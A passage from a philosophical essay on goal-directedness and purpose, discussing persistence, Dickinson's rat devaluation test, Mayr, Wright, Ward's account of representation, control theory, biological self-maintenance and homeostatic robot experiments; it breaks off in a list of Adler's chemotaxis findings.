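People often pursue their goals without much persistence. Okasha points out that they may pursue a goal only briefly, and that when an action fails they sometimes try another way but sometimes change their goal or give up. Tugby reports a similar example from Lowell Nissen, in which someone wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. These people have goals, however easily they abandon them. Okasha concludes that we count their behaviour as goal-directed because it comes from a mental representation of the goal, not because it resembles the way a body controls its temperature.

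A behavioural theorist could say that people who soon give up have goals to a small degree. That seems to confuse how long someone has a goal with whether they have it, since a student who gives up Portuguese in February really was trying to learn it in January.

The opposite case is behaviour that persists after its apparent goal has lost its value. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed that an action is goal-directed only if it depends on whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal. In his example, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive. If the rat still presses the lever, Dickinson counts the pressing as a habit.

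A simple version of the experiment could work like this:

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter gives half of them pellets followed by a drug that makes them ill, until they refuse to eat the pellets. The other half get the pellets and the drug on different days, so they still like the pellets.
3. All the rats return to the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers any food.

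The third step matters because a rat that received a pellet could learn on the spot that pressing now brings something nasty. Without any pellets, it has to combine what it learned about the lever with what it learned about the food. These invented figures show the two results that the test distinguishes:

| | Presses per minute if the rats still like the pellets | Presses per minute if they refuse the pellets |
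|---|---|---|
| Rats that press for the food | 12 | 4 |
| Rats that press from habit | 12 | 12 |

The rats that press from habit are more persistent, and their persistence is evidence that they are not pressing for food, because they keep working for pellets they would refuse to eat. The difference between persisting in an act and persisting toward an end explains part of this. Dickinson's test adds to that distinction by leaving the route open and changing whether the animal wants the outcome, whereas the behavioural theories vary where a system starts or what gets in its way.

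This is still a test of behaviour, since even the food's loss of value is observed as a refusal to eat. A behavioural theorist could therefore add sensitivity to value to the definition. But that would exclude the torpedo, since no experience could make it stop pursuing ships. It would also mean that giving up an end when it loses its value can be better evidence of purpose than persisting.

The test also doesn't show that a habitual rat has no end. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* notes that the apparatus in such experiments records a press whichever paw the rat uses. It also reports Sommerhoff's observation that a rat that has learned to run through a maze to food will swim there if the maze is flooded. If a habitual rat with a sore paw pressed the lever with the other one, it would be reaching the same result by a different movement. Its end could be to get the lever down, even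 if it no longer does so to get food.

Dickinson also required the animal to be sensitive to the causal link between its action and the outcome. If the food started to come from pulling a chain instead of pressing the lever, the animal would need to be able to learn this. Okasha thinks this requirement is too strict, because an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to work out what each possible action would cause. He prefers to ask whether the behaviour is so flexible and intelligent-seeming that no other explanation is feasible, though he admits that this test is vaguer.

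The hunting spider *Portia* shows how easily we can misjudge what lies behind an animal's behaviour. Okasha takes the example from Barrett, who argued in 2011 that simple mechanisms can produce complex behaviour by exploiting regularities in the surroundings. The spider appears to study the ground before setting off, then reaches its prey by detours that take the prey out of sight. Experiments have shown that it follows a simple rule based on whether it sees horizontal lines. This is good evidence that the spider doesn't plan its route, but weaker evidence that it has no goal, because the rule explains which way it turns and not why it began hunting.

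### Wanting, programs and past success

Andrew Woodfield took human wanting as the central case of having a goal, and thought we extend the idea to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. This account fits the trapped dog well, because the dog can want to leave whether or not the door opens. It fits a tadpole's development much less well, as Nagel had objected. Okasha agrees with Nagel, but adds that Woodfield could still be right that people treat tadpoles a little like human beings when they talk about tadpoles' goals.

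In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) defined goal-directed behaviour without referring to wants. He held that behaviour is goal-directed if a program controls it, where a program is coded or prearranged information that leads a process toward a goal. The program contains both the goal and the instructions for reaching it. Mayr thought that negative feedback only makes the process more precise, and that the mark of goal-seeking is a mechanism that starts the process.

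Mayr thought that many insects have *closed programs*, with complete instructions in their DNA. An *open program* allows experience to add to the inherited instructions. A gosling, for example, inherits a tendency to follow its parent but has to learn which animal or object to follow. Some programs, such as the one that controls a male turkey's courtship display, are in the nervous system. The marble has no program, because it moves by the same general laws as any other falling body.

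Mayr's treatment of machines is less consistent. He wrote that "the origin of a program is quite irrelevant for its definition", and that biologists and information theorists use "program" in strictly equivalent senses. Yet he also held that each program behind goal-directed behaviour is a result of natural selection, and that human artefacts are only analogous to goal-directed organisms. If a program's origin makes no difference, a computer-controlled torpedo should count as fully goal-directed.

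He also admitted that biologists infer the program from the behaviour, but this concerns only how they detect goals. Okasha raises a more serious objection. He doubts that the genome is a program that starts and directs an animal's behaviour, and calls the idea a metaphor at best, because genes respond to one another and to their surroundings, and whether a gene is active often depends on conditions outside the cell.

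Wright's account depends on history. An animal does something for the sake of an end, he proposed, if two conditions hold:

- The behaviour tends to bring about the end.
- The behaviour occurs *because* it tends to bring about the end.

The guinea pig's run meets both conditions. Running to the nest tends to get the animal under cover, and it runs there partly because doing so worked on earlier outings and for its ancestors. The marble's roll meets only the first condition, because the marble's tendency to end up at the bottom plays no part in making it roll.

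Wright's formula meets Perry's demand that a result must affect whether the response happens, without requiring future causes. The explanation still holds if a hawk catches the guinea pig halfway, because runs of that kind usually succeed. The formula also helps with the insects on the car bonnet, which are there because laying eggs on shiny surfaces used to get the eggs into water.

The formula has trouble with some of the other cases. Searching for an element that doesn't exist doesn't tend to find it, so the scientists fail Wright's first condition, just as they failed the 1943 theory's requirement for signals. The habitual rat presses because pressing used to bring food, so Wright's formula implies that it presses for the sake of food it refuses to eat. A defender could say that food is the purpose of the habit and not of the rat, but then there would be two kinds of purpose, and only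 the habit's would depend on history.

If a freak chemical accident had produced an exact copy of a bacterium an hour ago, the copy would swim toward sugar as the original does, but none of its behavior would result from past success. A strict history theory implies that the copy has no goal yet, though its descendants might have one after a few generations. That seems hard to believe about two bacteria that are identical in every part and swimming side by side. Still, a supporter could reply that intuitions about such an unlikely event are weak evidence.

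### What makes an inner state a goal

Okasha thinks something like Mayr's view might hold without the idea of a program. Goal-directed processes may all involve an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. In some animals, the system compares the represented goal with its actual state and then changes that state to match. The representation need not be conscious, and conscious human intentions would be a special case. Okasha is less sure that the proposal covers a tadpole's growth, because genes would probably have to represent the adult frog.

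The word "represents" needs limits, since almost any cause of behaviour might otherwise count as a representation. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) proposes that a state shaping what a system does is a representation only if it can contribute to an outcome through different behaviours. Ward calls a state that reliably produces one specific behaviour a *trigger*.

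An intention to get the last ingredient for dinner passes the test because it could lead a person to go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. A brain state that makes a monkey grasp an object also passes if the monkey uses different fingers or movements depending on the object's shape and the starting position of its hand. Even a state that has always produced the same grip passes if it would have produced a different one after the monkey lost a finger.

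The heart, by contrast, distributes oxygen only by contracting and moving the blood, so Ward doesn't think its beats represent an instruction to distribute oxygen. A motor nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is also a trigger, as are the spinning arms of the Watt governor, which can open the steam valve only by moving the same linked parts. The governor, Nagel's model of a goal-directed machine, therefore contains no representation of its goal, at least in the position of its arms.

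Ward adds that the state's contribution to the outcome must be specific, roughly meaning that small changes in the state would produce small changes in the outcome. Some states of the cerebellum keep a person balanced while throwing a ball. The throw depends on these states, but they don't represent throwing, because they contribute in the same way to many other actions.

Ward's test suggests a difference in what causes Dickinson's rats to press the lever. An inner state that makes a rat press a lever, pull a chain or walk to a bowl, depending on which brings food, plausibly represents getting food. A state that can only make the rat press the lever doesn't represent food. It might still represent getting the lever down, if it could make the rat do that with either paw.

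Ward discusses the objection that any system has many behaviours if they are described finely enough. A heart beating 80 times a minute could count as behaving differently from one beating 90 times, so it would pass the test. One possible reply is that the differences that count depend on what researchers are trying to explain. Ward recognises that this makes representation relative to the researchers' interests, which is awkward for anyone who wants an inner state to settle the goal independently of observers. Another reply is that two behaviours differ only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently. Ward thinks this reply needs more work and may be circular.

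The test also resembles the behavioural definitions. Reaching the same outcome in different ways is plasticity, here applied to what one state can do instead of to the whole system. This brings back the problem of the non-existent element. The scientists' intention can't contribute in any way to finding it, so we would have to say that it *would* contribute if the element existed. An inner state is something in the present that could have a goal, but explaining what makes something its goal seems to require the same "would" that caused trouble with the dog.

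The test also doesn't show exactly what a state represents. Ward asks whether a state is a representation at all, which is a separate question from what gives it its content. The state that guides the plankton could pass the test whether it represents dim light or safety from fish. Looking inside the plankton could show which sensor the state depends on, but we would expect the same sensor whether the plankton were seeking dim light or hiding from fish.

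### Reference signals

Supporters of the feedback theory also posit an inner goal state. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* explains it with a car's cruise control. The driver gets the car to 65 miles per hour and presses a button, which stores that speed as a *reference signal*. A comparator finds the difference between this signal and the measured speed, and the system adjusts the fuel to reduce the difference. The purpose is the reference signal, which exists before the correction begins.

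The engineer William T. Powers based a general theory of behaviour, *perceptual control theory*, on this arrangement. It holds that organisms act to keep what they perceive close to an inner reference. The cruise control keeps only the speed it senses close to its reference, while its fuel use varies with hills and headwinds. On this account, the salmon with no home stream goes on acting because what it smells doesn't match its stored reference for a certain smell.

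On a steep hill, the reference signal can differ from the end that the car's behaviour suggests. Suppose the reference is still 65 miles per hour, but the car can manage only 50 with the throttle fully open. The throttle stays open because the car hasn't reached 65. If a gust slows the car to 45, it returns to 50 when the gust stops, so an observer who saw only this stretch of road would record a persistent return to 50. The observer could discover the reference by testing the car on a level road, but the goal was 65 on the hill as well.

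On this reply, the reference signal is the goal, so a system can have a goal that it never reaches or even approaches. Whether it persists toward that goal depends on its sensors, power and surroundings. The theory still explains purpose by ordinary mechanisms and applies equally to machines and animals, but its supporters can no longer define purpose by behaviour alone and have to look inside the system.

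Requiring an inner goal state would exclude the marble and Taylor's towed torpedo, since neither has a comparator. But the Watt governor doesn't obviously have a separate reference signal either. The speed it maintains depends on the weight of its arms and how they connect to the valve. Either the governor has no goal on this view, or its construction counts as a built-in reference, in which case the shape of the bowl could count as one for the marble.

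According to *Teleology*, the philosopher Frederick Adams made a similar proposal about thermostats. He suggested that the dial's position represents the target temperature, even if the room never reaches it. Woodfield objected that this is only a metaphor, because the usual examples of representing something that doesn't exist are thoughts, and a thermostat has nothing much like a mind.

The objection succeeds if having a goal requires thought. Otherwise it is partly a dispute about words, because the dial determines which temperatures count as errors whether or not we call it a representation. Under Ward's test, the case that the dial represents 20 degrees is probably stronger if the thermostat can reach that temperature by turning on a heater, turning on a cooler or opening a window than if it can only switch a heater.

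According to *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, organisms and machines differ fundamentally in where the reference comes from. A person sets a cruise control's reference speed from outside by pressing buttons, but a human driver has no such buttons. A passenger can ask the driver to slow down, but the driver may ignore the request or speed up to annoy the passenger. So a human driver's reference speed seems to come from somewhere in the brain.

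The difference between the driver and the cruise control is real, but it depends on where we draw the system's boundary. In Powers's theory, control systems form a hierarchy in which higher ones set the references for lower ones. A driver who is late may choose a higher speed to arrive on time. An engineer could add a computer that set the car's speed to meet an arrival time. The reference for speed would then come from inside the car, but someone would still have chosen the destination. The driver's highest goals may also originate outside the driver, in upbringing or natural selection. An inner reference can therefore show what a system's end is without showing that the end belongs to the system in the sense that interested Jonas.

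### Goals projected by observers

Okasha also considers the possibility that no inner state is common to all the processes that people call goal-directed. A tadpole becomes a frog, an injured salamander grows a new limb, and a salmon finds its home stream. Each reaches a fairly constant result despite disturbances, but the explanations are quite different, and understanding one does not explain how the others work. The similarity may lie in how people react to these processes. On this view, they remind us of what would happen if someone had the result in mind, so we *project* goals onto nature.

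Psychology gives the idea some support. Okasha cites many studies that suggest people tend from a young age to see intention and purpose where there is none. He argues that philosophers who treated their own judgements about goals as data may have had the same bias. He also notes that most biologists rarely use the term "goal-directed", although it is common in neuroscience and psychology.

The variety of mechanisms is weaker evidence than it first appears. Bird wings and aeroplane wings differ in their parts and origins, but both provide lift, and observers didn't invent that similarity. Keeping a result constant despite disturbances could likewise be a real property of many unlike things. The variety does suggest that this property may not explain very much by itself. A biologist who knows that both the salmon and the salamander have it still has to study each separately.

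The evidence of bias shows only that people attribute too many goals, so some attributions may still be right. Okasha himself thinks that if inner representations cause much of human behaviour, there is every reason to think they may also cause some animal behaviour, because humans and other animals have shared ancestry and similar nervous systems. He reports that the animal behaviour researcher David McFarland called even human goal-directedness a delusion produced by natural selection. On that view, projection would need a different explanation, because people would have no real goals of their own to use as a model for what they see in a tadpole.

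## Whether persistence defines purpose or follows from it

A guinea pig that keeps running back to its nest is persistent, and most people would say it has a purpose. There are several ways to connect these facts. On the *definition view*, to have a purpose is to hold to an end despite disturbance. On the *evidence view*, persistence is a sign of purpose, but something else determines the animal's end. On the *effect view*, the animal persists because it has that end.

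Persistence can be both an effect of purpose and evidence of it, as smoke is of fire. But if purpose simply is persistence, it can't also cause persistence. Persistence could be evidence of purpose without being its effect if, for example, natural selection gave an animal both an end and the persistence to pursue it.

### Persistence as a definition

Suppose someone carries a guinea pig to the far side of the lawn three times, and it runs home each time. A child asks why it keeps going back and is told that its purpose is to get home. If "purpose" only means a tendency to keep going back, the answer repeats what the child already knew. "Purposeful systems persist" would then be true by definition, like "triangles have three sides".

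Such an answer does explain a little. If we hear that a broken vase was fragile, we learn that the blow need not have been hard. Similarly, the child learns that the guinea pig's return was no accident and that the animal would probably return from other places too. But the answer doesn't explain why the animal persists. To explain that, we have to describe its senses, memory and nerves, and that explanation works equally well without the word "purpose".

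On the definition view, a goal's origin is also irrelevant. Tugby describes goal-directedness on such theories as a "here-and-now" property that depends on how a system's parts work together. A device that came together by accident could have a goal. A designer's intention also doesn't guarantee that a device will have the intended goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a weapon might in practice seek out innocent victims. Tugby adds that these theories are meant to explain goals without mentioning goals or intentions. Explaining a torpedo's goal by what its engineers intended would be explaining one purpose by another.

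Supporters of the definition view can acknowledge that the navy gave the torpedo its target, but they treat this as a fact about the torpedo's history and say it does not affect whether the torpedo has a purpose.

### What the founders committed themselves to

In the simplest graded version of the definition view, a system would have more purpose the more disturbance it could withstand, though none of the founding accounts makes quite so strong a claim.

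Rosenblueth and colleagues classified behaviour as either purposeful or not, and as either controlled by feedback or not. They divided only prediction into orders. Their account makes control by error the mark of teleological behaviour, but it doesn't require success in holding a course. It also commits them to ignoring origins when they classify behaviour. They wrote that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, whether born of another cat or "synthesized" in a laboratory.

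Sommerhoff came closer to a graded test, because directive correlation increases with the range of circumstances it covers. But tenacity also includes how long a disturbance lasts. According to Nagel, whom Okasha quotes, Sommerhoff wanted an account that would cover people, living things without intentions, and inanimate systems alike. That commits him to counting the torpedo as purposive, relative to whatever end an observer specifies.

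Ashby asked whether a system stays within a given region of states, which is a yes-or-no question for each region. One could compare regions by size, but he didn't use size to measure purpose. He held something like the view that persistence defines a goal, which commits him to saying that the pendulum has one. But he used survival as a separate standard for whether a goal suits the animal that has it.

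Lee and McShea don't offer their recent graded scores as a definition of purpose, and they deliberately postpone the search for necessary and sufficient conditions. The high score of a marble in treacle is therefore a less serious problem for their measure than it would be for a definition.

### Persistence as evidence

Nagel argued that people reliably judge whether an animal's behaviour has a goal, even though they can't inspect the program that supposedly controls the animal. He therefore looked for a definition based on behaviour. Okasha objects that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we can tell that it is, which is at best a fallible guide to what makes it so.

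Measles is a useful comparison. Doctors recognised it by its rash long before anyone could detect the virus, and they were often right. But the rash is only a sign of measles. Some people catch the virus without developing the usual rash, and other illnesses cause similar rashes.

Okasha's criticism defeats Nagel's argument, but it doesn't show that Nagel's conclusion is false. Some properties consist of the behaviour we recognise them by. Someone who regularly runs 100 metres in ten seconds is a fast runner, and those times aren't symptoms of some hidden quality. Nagel could say that purpose is more like being a fast runner than like having measles, which is distinct from its symptoms. To answer him, Okasha needs his other points, such as that the same behaviour can fit several goals.

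Tugby discusses some examples that make the measles comparison more attractive. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined an electric wire with a device that cuts the power the instant something touches it. The wire is live beforehand, but it doesn't fit the definition one might give of a live wire, that current would flow through any conductor that touched it. David Lewis described the opposite case. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but if anyone struck it, a man who hates the noise would come over and tear it apart.

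The trapped dog is like the wire because it is trying to leave, even if the cold air would make it stay once the door opened. Realists about powers conclude that what a thing *would* do is a symptom of its powers, and Tugby explores the same idea for goals. On this version of the evidence view, a system's goal explains why it would return to its course, not the other way around.

On this version, if we know about the goal only through the behaviour it produces, citing the goal explains little more than the definition view did. Tugby also notes that most or even all powers might count as goal-directed, depending on how much plasticity and persistence we require. For example, a vase might then have the goal of breaking.

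The strength of the evidence depends on how often things without goals behave in the same way. These figures are invented:

| Behaviour | Share of things with goals that do it | Share of things without goals that do it | Effect on the odds that a thing has a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns after a push | 90% | 60% | multiplies them by 1.5 |
| Goes round an unfamiliar obstacle | 50% | 1% | multiplies them by 50 |

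Returning after a push is weak evidence of a goal here because marbles and pendulums do it too. Going round an obstacle is much stronger evidence, although half of the things with goals fail to do it. To get real figures, someone would first have to sort things into those with goals and those without. If they sorted them by whether they returned after a push, the top row would be 100 per cent and 0 per cent, which would only repeat the definition. Supporters of the evidence view therefore need another way to say what a goal is.

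### Persistence as an effect

Supporters of the effect view also need to define a creature's own ends without referring to persistence. They hold that a creature persists toward certain ends because those ends are its own. If "its own ends" means the ends it persists toward, the claim is circular.

An inner goal state, such as a cruise control's stored speed, can help cause persistence, but having one doesn't show that the end is the system's own.

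Bedau suggests deciding whether a system is goal-directed by looking at who benefits. An animal might have an organ like a marble in a bowl that helps it balance, or people might put a marble in a bowl on a table to see whether the table is steady. The marble moves just as any other marble would, but Bedau says it belongs to a goal-directed system because its movement benefits the animal or the people. This criterion is independent of persistence, because the marble is equally persistent whether or not its movement benefits anyone.

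Bedau's account is too broad for the effect view, however, because it also includes a steam engine with a governor, which benefits the people who use it. A thing's own end would have to benefit the thing itself. Bedau says that water is good for a plant because it promotes the plant's own interests, which don't depend on what anyone else wants. A vortex in an emptying bath needs a constant flow of water to last, but the water isn't good for it because a vortex has no interests.

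That fits what most people would say, but Bedau leaves it to a theory of value to explain why plants have interests and vortices don't. If that theory says that a plant's interests depend on its natural ends, the explanation is circular. Bedau replies that purpose and value could still be an informative pair of concepts, even if each helps to define the other. This seems fair if we only want to know how the concepts are related. It is less helpful for a causal claim, because to test whether having its own ends makes a creature persist, we have to know which creatures have such ends before we see how persistent they are.

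Self-maintenance looks more promising, because biologists can study it without first deciding what is good for anything.

### Two mixed cases

If self-maintenance is the source of a system's own ends, it should be possible for a system to have self-maintenance without tenacity, or tenacity without self-maintenance. Both cases seem to occur.

| | Tenacious | Not tenacious |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-maintaining** | a bacterium swimming toward sugar and feeding on it | a starving rat that is still alive but no longer gets up for food |
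| **Not self-maintaining** | a torpedo following a ship | a roulette wheel |

Most people on either side would say that the bacterium has an end and the roulette wheel doesn't. The wheel counts as non-persistent only because nothing brings the ball back toward any particular number. The ball finishes in a pocket however hard the croupier throws it, so with respect to landing in *some* pocket, the wheel is as persistent as a marble in a bowl.

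If persistence defines purpose, the torpedo has a purpose in the full sense, regardless of its dependence on the navy. The starving rat is a harder case, because the definition implies that food is no longer the rat's end, or is its end only to a small degree. A defender of the definition could reply that the rat *would* look for food if it were stronger. But then the purpose depends on something still present in the rat while it lies there, which is close to admitting that persistence was only a sign of purpose.

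On the evidence view, behaviour alone cannot settle either case. The torpedo's course suggests that it has a goal. It probably does if a goal is an inner state that guides behaviour, but it doesn't if having a goal requires having something to lose. The rat's stillness is only weak evidence that it isn't seeking food, because a rat that badly wanted food might lack the strength to move.

Supporters of the effect view who base ends on need must deny that the torpedo has an end of its own, and so accept that something else, such as good steering, can make a system just as persistent. They must also say that the rat still has the end of feeding but is too weak to persist. Both answers are reasonable, but together they mean that persistence, or the lack of it, doesn't show whether a system has ends of its own.

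The mixed cases show that self-maintenance and tenacity are different properties, at least if we can identify self-maintenance without relying on persistence. They don't show which view is right, because supporters of either view can describe them in their own terms.

### Is self-maintenance just another kind of persistence?

A critic could doubt that self-maintenance differs from persistence. A living cell stays alive despite heat, cold and wear, which sounds like persistence in a state. If self-maintenance is only that, then the effect view, which holds that persistence follows from purpose, explains one kind of persistence by another.

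Defenders answer that self-maintenance depends on how a system's parts are related rather than how much the system can survive. Their criterion is closure, the mutual dependence of a system's constraints. Moreno and Mossio (2015) make this more exact by requiring each constraint to make at least one other constraint possible and to depend on at least one itself. The system must also be open to energy and materials from outside, which it needs to maintain this mutual dependence.

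A cell makes its own membrane and enzymes, and each of these helps sustain the cell's other parts. A torpedo's casing holds its battery in place, but nothing in the torpedo makes or repairs the casing. Gently heating a thin layer of liquid from below can produce a regular pattern of circulating currents. The pattern guides the flow that sustains it but doesn't affect the heat source. A living cell, by contrast, controls some of the conditions it depends on, for instance by finding fuel and removing waste.

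In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) also require the system to be differentiated, which roughly means that different parts must contribute in different ways, as the membrane and the enzymes do.

None of this is about how large or prolonged a disturbance the system can withstand. A mountain lasts for millions of years without closure, while a newly formed cell may have closure and die at the first sharp change in temperature. So the defenders are right that self-maintenance isn't the same as tenacity.

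Self-maintenance and persistence overlap, however. A cell that replaces a worn-out enzyme corrects a disturbance from inside itself, so anything that maintains itself is persistent to some small extent. Saying that living things keep themselves going because they are self-maintaining is therefore almost empty. The effect view is more informative as an explanation of why a bacterium keeps swimming toward sugar, because a cell could make its own parts while drifting wherever the water took it.

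But if such a drifting cell is possible, self-maintenance doesn't by itself produce the pursuit of food. Swimming toward food also requires sensors, something to move with and a way to connect them. A defender can reply that cells that don't respond to falling fuel tend to die, so most of the cells we find do respond. This explains persistence in terms of precariousness without being circular. But it would explain why responsive cells are common even if nothing mattered to any of them.

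Closure may also identify the wrong systems. García-Valdecasas (2021) argues in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction's product speeds up the reaction, meets the defining conditions of autopoiesis although it isn't alive and has no purpose. He also argues that closure can't supply the norms by which things go well or badly for an organism.

Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, consider closure very unlikely outside biology, but they allow that ecosystems might have it and regard simpler self-organising systems as controversial. If a forest turned out to have closure, they would have to say that it had purposes. Many people would find that harder to believe of a forest than of a bacterium.

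Closure therefore lets the effect view avoid circularity, because researchers can look for closure without measuring tenacity. But the definition of closure does not establish that a system with this property has *ends*.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Some of this disagreement may concern only the word "purpose". *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Rudolf Carnap, describes his method of *explication*, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one for a particular use. The new concept should be exact, similar to the old one, fruitful and simple, but these requirements can conflict. For example, biologists stopped counting whales as fish because a narrower concept of fish was more useful, even though it departed from ordinary usage. On this approach, there is no single correct replacement, and several can coexist.

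Here is how two possible replacements for "purpose" compare:

| | Holding to an end despite disturbance | Pursuing an end that helps to maintain oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Exactness | good, once someone specifies the end and the disturbances | good, if biologists can tell which parts maintain which |
| Similarity | misses people who soon give up, and may include the marble | misses the torpedo, and a person who drowns trying to save a stranger |
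| Fruitfulness | useful for designing and comparing regulators | possibly useful for explaining how organs can malfunction |
| Simplicity | fairly simple | more complicated |

An engineer could adopt one definition and a physiologist the other, and neither would be mistaken. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Jonas could have made the same complaint about cybernetics. A formula for directive correlation doesn't show whether a bacterium has anything to lose. Carnap replied to Strawson that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so they may disappear when we state them more exactly.

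In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to find out whether a dispute is verbal. He uses an example from William James, in which a man runs round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People agree about who moved where, but argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it.

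Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word and seeing whether the parties still disagree about anything. Here that means banning "purpose" and close relatives such as "goal", "end" and "aim". In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", while Jonas denied that it had a purpose. Without those words, Rosenblueth and colleagues are claiming that signals from the ship guide the torpedo's steering, and Jonas is claiming that nothing is at stake for the torpedo in hitting the ship. Both claims can be true, so this part of the dispute is largely verbal.

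Other disagreements remain, such as whether a bacterium's survival matters to it in a sense that goes beyond whether it continues to exist. Jonas thought it does, and many biologists would deny this. It is hard to restate the disagreement without "matters" or a similar word, which might suggest that it is verbal too. But Chalmers allows an exception for concepts so basic that no other words can express them. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning it could leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. "Matters to" could be a similar case, so being unable to restate the disagreement without it wouldn't show that Jonas and his critics agree about bacteria.

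Nagel and Okasha also disagree about explanation. Nagel thought that the way a system keeps a result constant puts it in an important class, whatever the system is made of. Okasha doubts this because the mechanisms behind such results differ so much. We can discuss this without the banned words by asking what else we can predict about a system once we know it keeps some result constant.

The effect view also still makes a causal claim. Suppose two systems have equally good sensors, power and steering, but only one has to keep renewing itself to exist. On the effect view, the one that does should usually hold its course through more disturbance, or at least through more of the disturbances that threaten it. The definition view is compatible with any result. If the two systems did equally well, people could still call only one of them purposeful, but they could no longer say that having something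 to lose had made it more persistent.

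## Whether self-maintaining systems pursue their ends more persistently

Suppose an antelope and an equally well-equipped robot have to cross the same plain to the same river, but only the antelope needs the water. If need makes a creature more persistent, the antelope should do better when wind, mud and fences get in the way.

The *equal-equipment prediction* is that a self-maintaining system won't pursue its ends more persistently than another system with the same equipment. Under this prediction, how well a system keeps moving toward its end despite disturbance depends on what it can sense, how strongly it corrects errors and how many responses it has, regardless of what it stands to lose.

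On the *upkeep prediction*, a system pursues an end differently if reaching that end helps to keep the system in existence. The difference could take several forms:

- The system might withstand larger or longer disturbances of a familiar kind, such as a stronger wind.
- It might recover from more kinds of disturbance, including some that neither it nor its ancestors had met.
- It might stop when it has met its need, and start again when the need returns.

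Only the first two would make it more tenacious.

### Robots with swapped sensors

Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000) applied Ashby's ideas to a simulated robot that approaches lights. As Williams describes it in *Homeostatic Adaptive Networks* (2006), the robot had a round body, two light sensors set well apart, and an artificial neural network, a set of connected units whose activity drove the motors. Each connection had its own rule for changing strength, which applied only while the receiving unit was too active or not active enough. A network whose activity stayed within bounds therefore kept its settings, as the homeostat did while its magnets stayed near the centre.

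A computer bred the robots over many generations, favouring those that approached a series of lights and kept their activity within bounds. Di Paolo tested the resulting controllers on several hundred more lights, kept the stable ones and swapped the robots' left and right sensors. The swap makes a robot that steers toward the brighter side turn away from the light, and the breeding had not prepared the robots for this change.

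After the swap, the robots at first lost the ability to approach lights. In most of them, activity also went out of bounds and the connections began to change. About half of the stable controllers eventually approached lights again. Recovery was slow, and it took longer when the swap came later in a robot's life. Robots also recovered from large changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

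This is evidence of recovery from a new kind of disturbance, much like the recovery Ashby described for an autopilot with reversed controls, but not evidence that upkeep matters. Di Paolo treats the activity of the units as the robot's essential variables, but when that activity goes out of bounds, the settings change and the robot suffers no other harm, as with the homeostat. According to Williams, Di Paolo argued in 2003 that robots would need fundamental properties of biological organisation to have purposes of their own.

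The link between the two tasks also depended on luck. The breeding rewarded robots for approaching lights and staying within bounds at the same time, but it did not ensure that losing the light would push a robot out of bounds. Iizuka and Di Paolo (2008) point out in *Extended Homeostatic Adaptation* that some controllers stay within bounds even when they fail to approach the light. Nothing then triggers a change in their connections, so they persist in the wrong behavior.

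Iizuka and Di Paolo strengthened the link by setting the units so that activity would fall out of bounds without enough light, and by running half the trials in the dark, where they rewarded robots for *failing* to stay within bounds. Every robot started each trial with random connections, so it had to organise itself before it could approach anything.

They bred ten populations for 4,000 generations with both changes, ten with only the dark trials, and ten with neither. They then took the best robot from each population and swapped its sensors in 100 trials. A robot counted as recovered if it approached at least ten lights in a row by the time the 300th light appeared. The robots with both changes all had a high success rate and adapted more reliably than the others.

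A tighter link between an internal condition and a task can therefore help a system recover. But Iizuka and Di Paolo chose this link, and an engineer could choose one for almost any task. In *Evolving Plastic Neural Controllers stabilized by Homeostatic Mechanisms*, Hoinville and Henaff (2004) used related mechanisms in a one-legged robot that slid along a rail and had to reach a speed set by an operator. The robot's continued existence did not depend on reaching that speed. In other work, Iizuka and Di Paolo gave a simulated agent two separate regions of stable activity, and it developed preferences that lasted but could also switch, although again nothing was at stake for the agent.

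Animals may have the same problem as the robots that stayed within bounds while failing. Stolting and Beer (2025), in *When Can Activity-Dependent Homeostatic Plasticity Maintain Circuit-Level Dynamic Properties*, note that nerve cells adjust themselves to keep their average activity moderate, but successful behaviour often has stricter requirements. An animal could presumably walk the wrong way while all its nerve cells were at a healthy level of activity.

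Williams gives reasons to think recovering from the swap was easier than it sounds. A robot can reach a light with a single sensor by moving in loops, and swapping the sensors hardly affects a robot that uses only one. The robots took smooth paths before the swap and looping ones afterwards. In *Evolving robust robots using homeostatic oscillators*, Di Paolo describes some other simulated robots that could cope with the complete loss of a sensor.

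When another researcher, Balaam, rebuilt the original experiment, fewer than half the robots recovered. Balaam also found that almost 10 per cent of random networks of the same size approached the light without any breeding. At that rate, a robot that tried seven unrelated random networks would have about a 52 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked.

This weakens the claim that the robots did something difficult, but the internal bounds are still useful. A random search needs something to stop it once it reaches a good setting, and the link between light and activity can do that. There are other ways to build an adaptable robot, though. In *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses*, Urzelai and Floreano evolved the rules by which a robot's neural connections change as it moves around, and their robots adapted quickly to new environments.

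### Bacteria drawn to chemicals they cannot use

Bacteria do have something to lose, but what they pursue does not always sustain them. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, list five findings that the biologist Julius Adler published in 1969. They concern *chemotaxis*, or movement toward or away from chemicals, in *E. coli*:

1. Some chemicals that the bacteria use extensively in their metabolism do not attract them.
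2. Some chemicals that they cannot use do attract them.
3. Chemicals attract them even when they already have another one that they can use.
4. Chemicals with similar structures compete with each other as attractants, but unrelated chemicals do not.
5. Some mutants no longer swim toward certain chemicals, although they can still use them.

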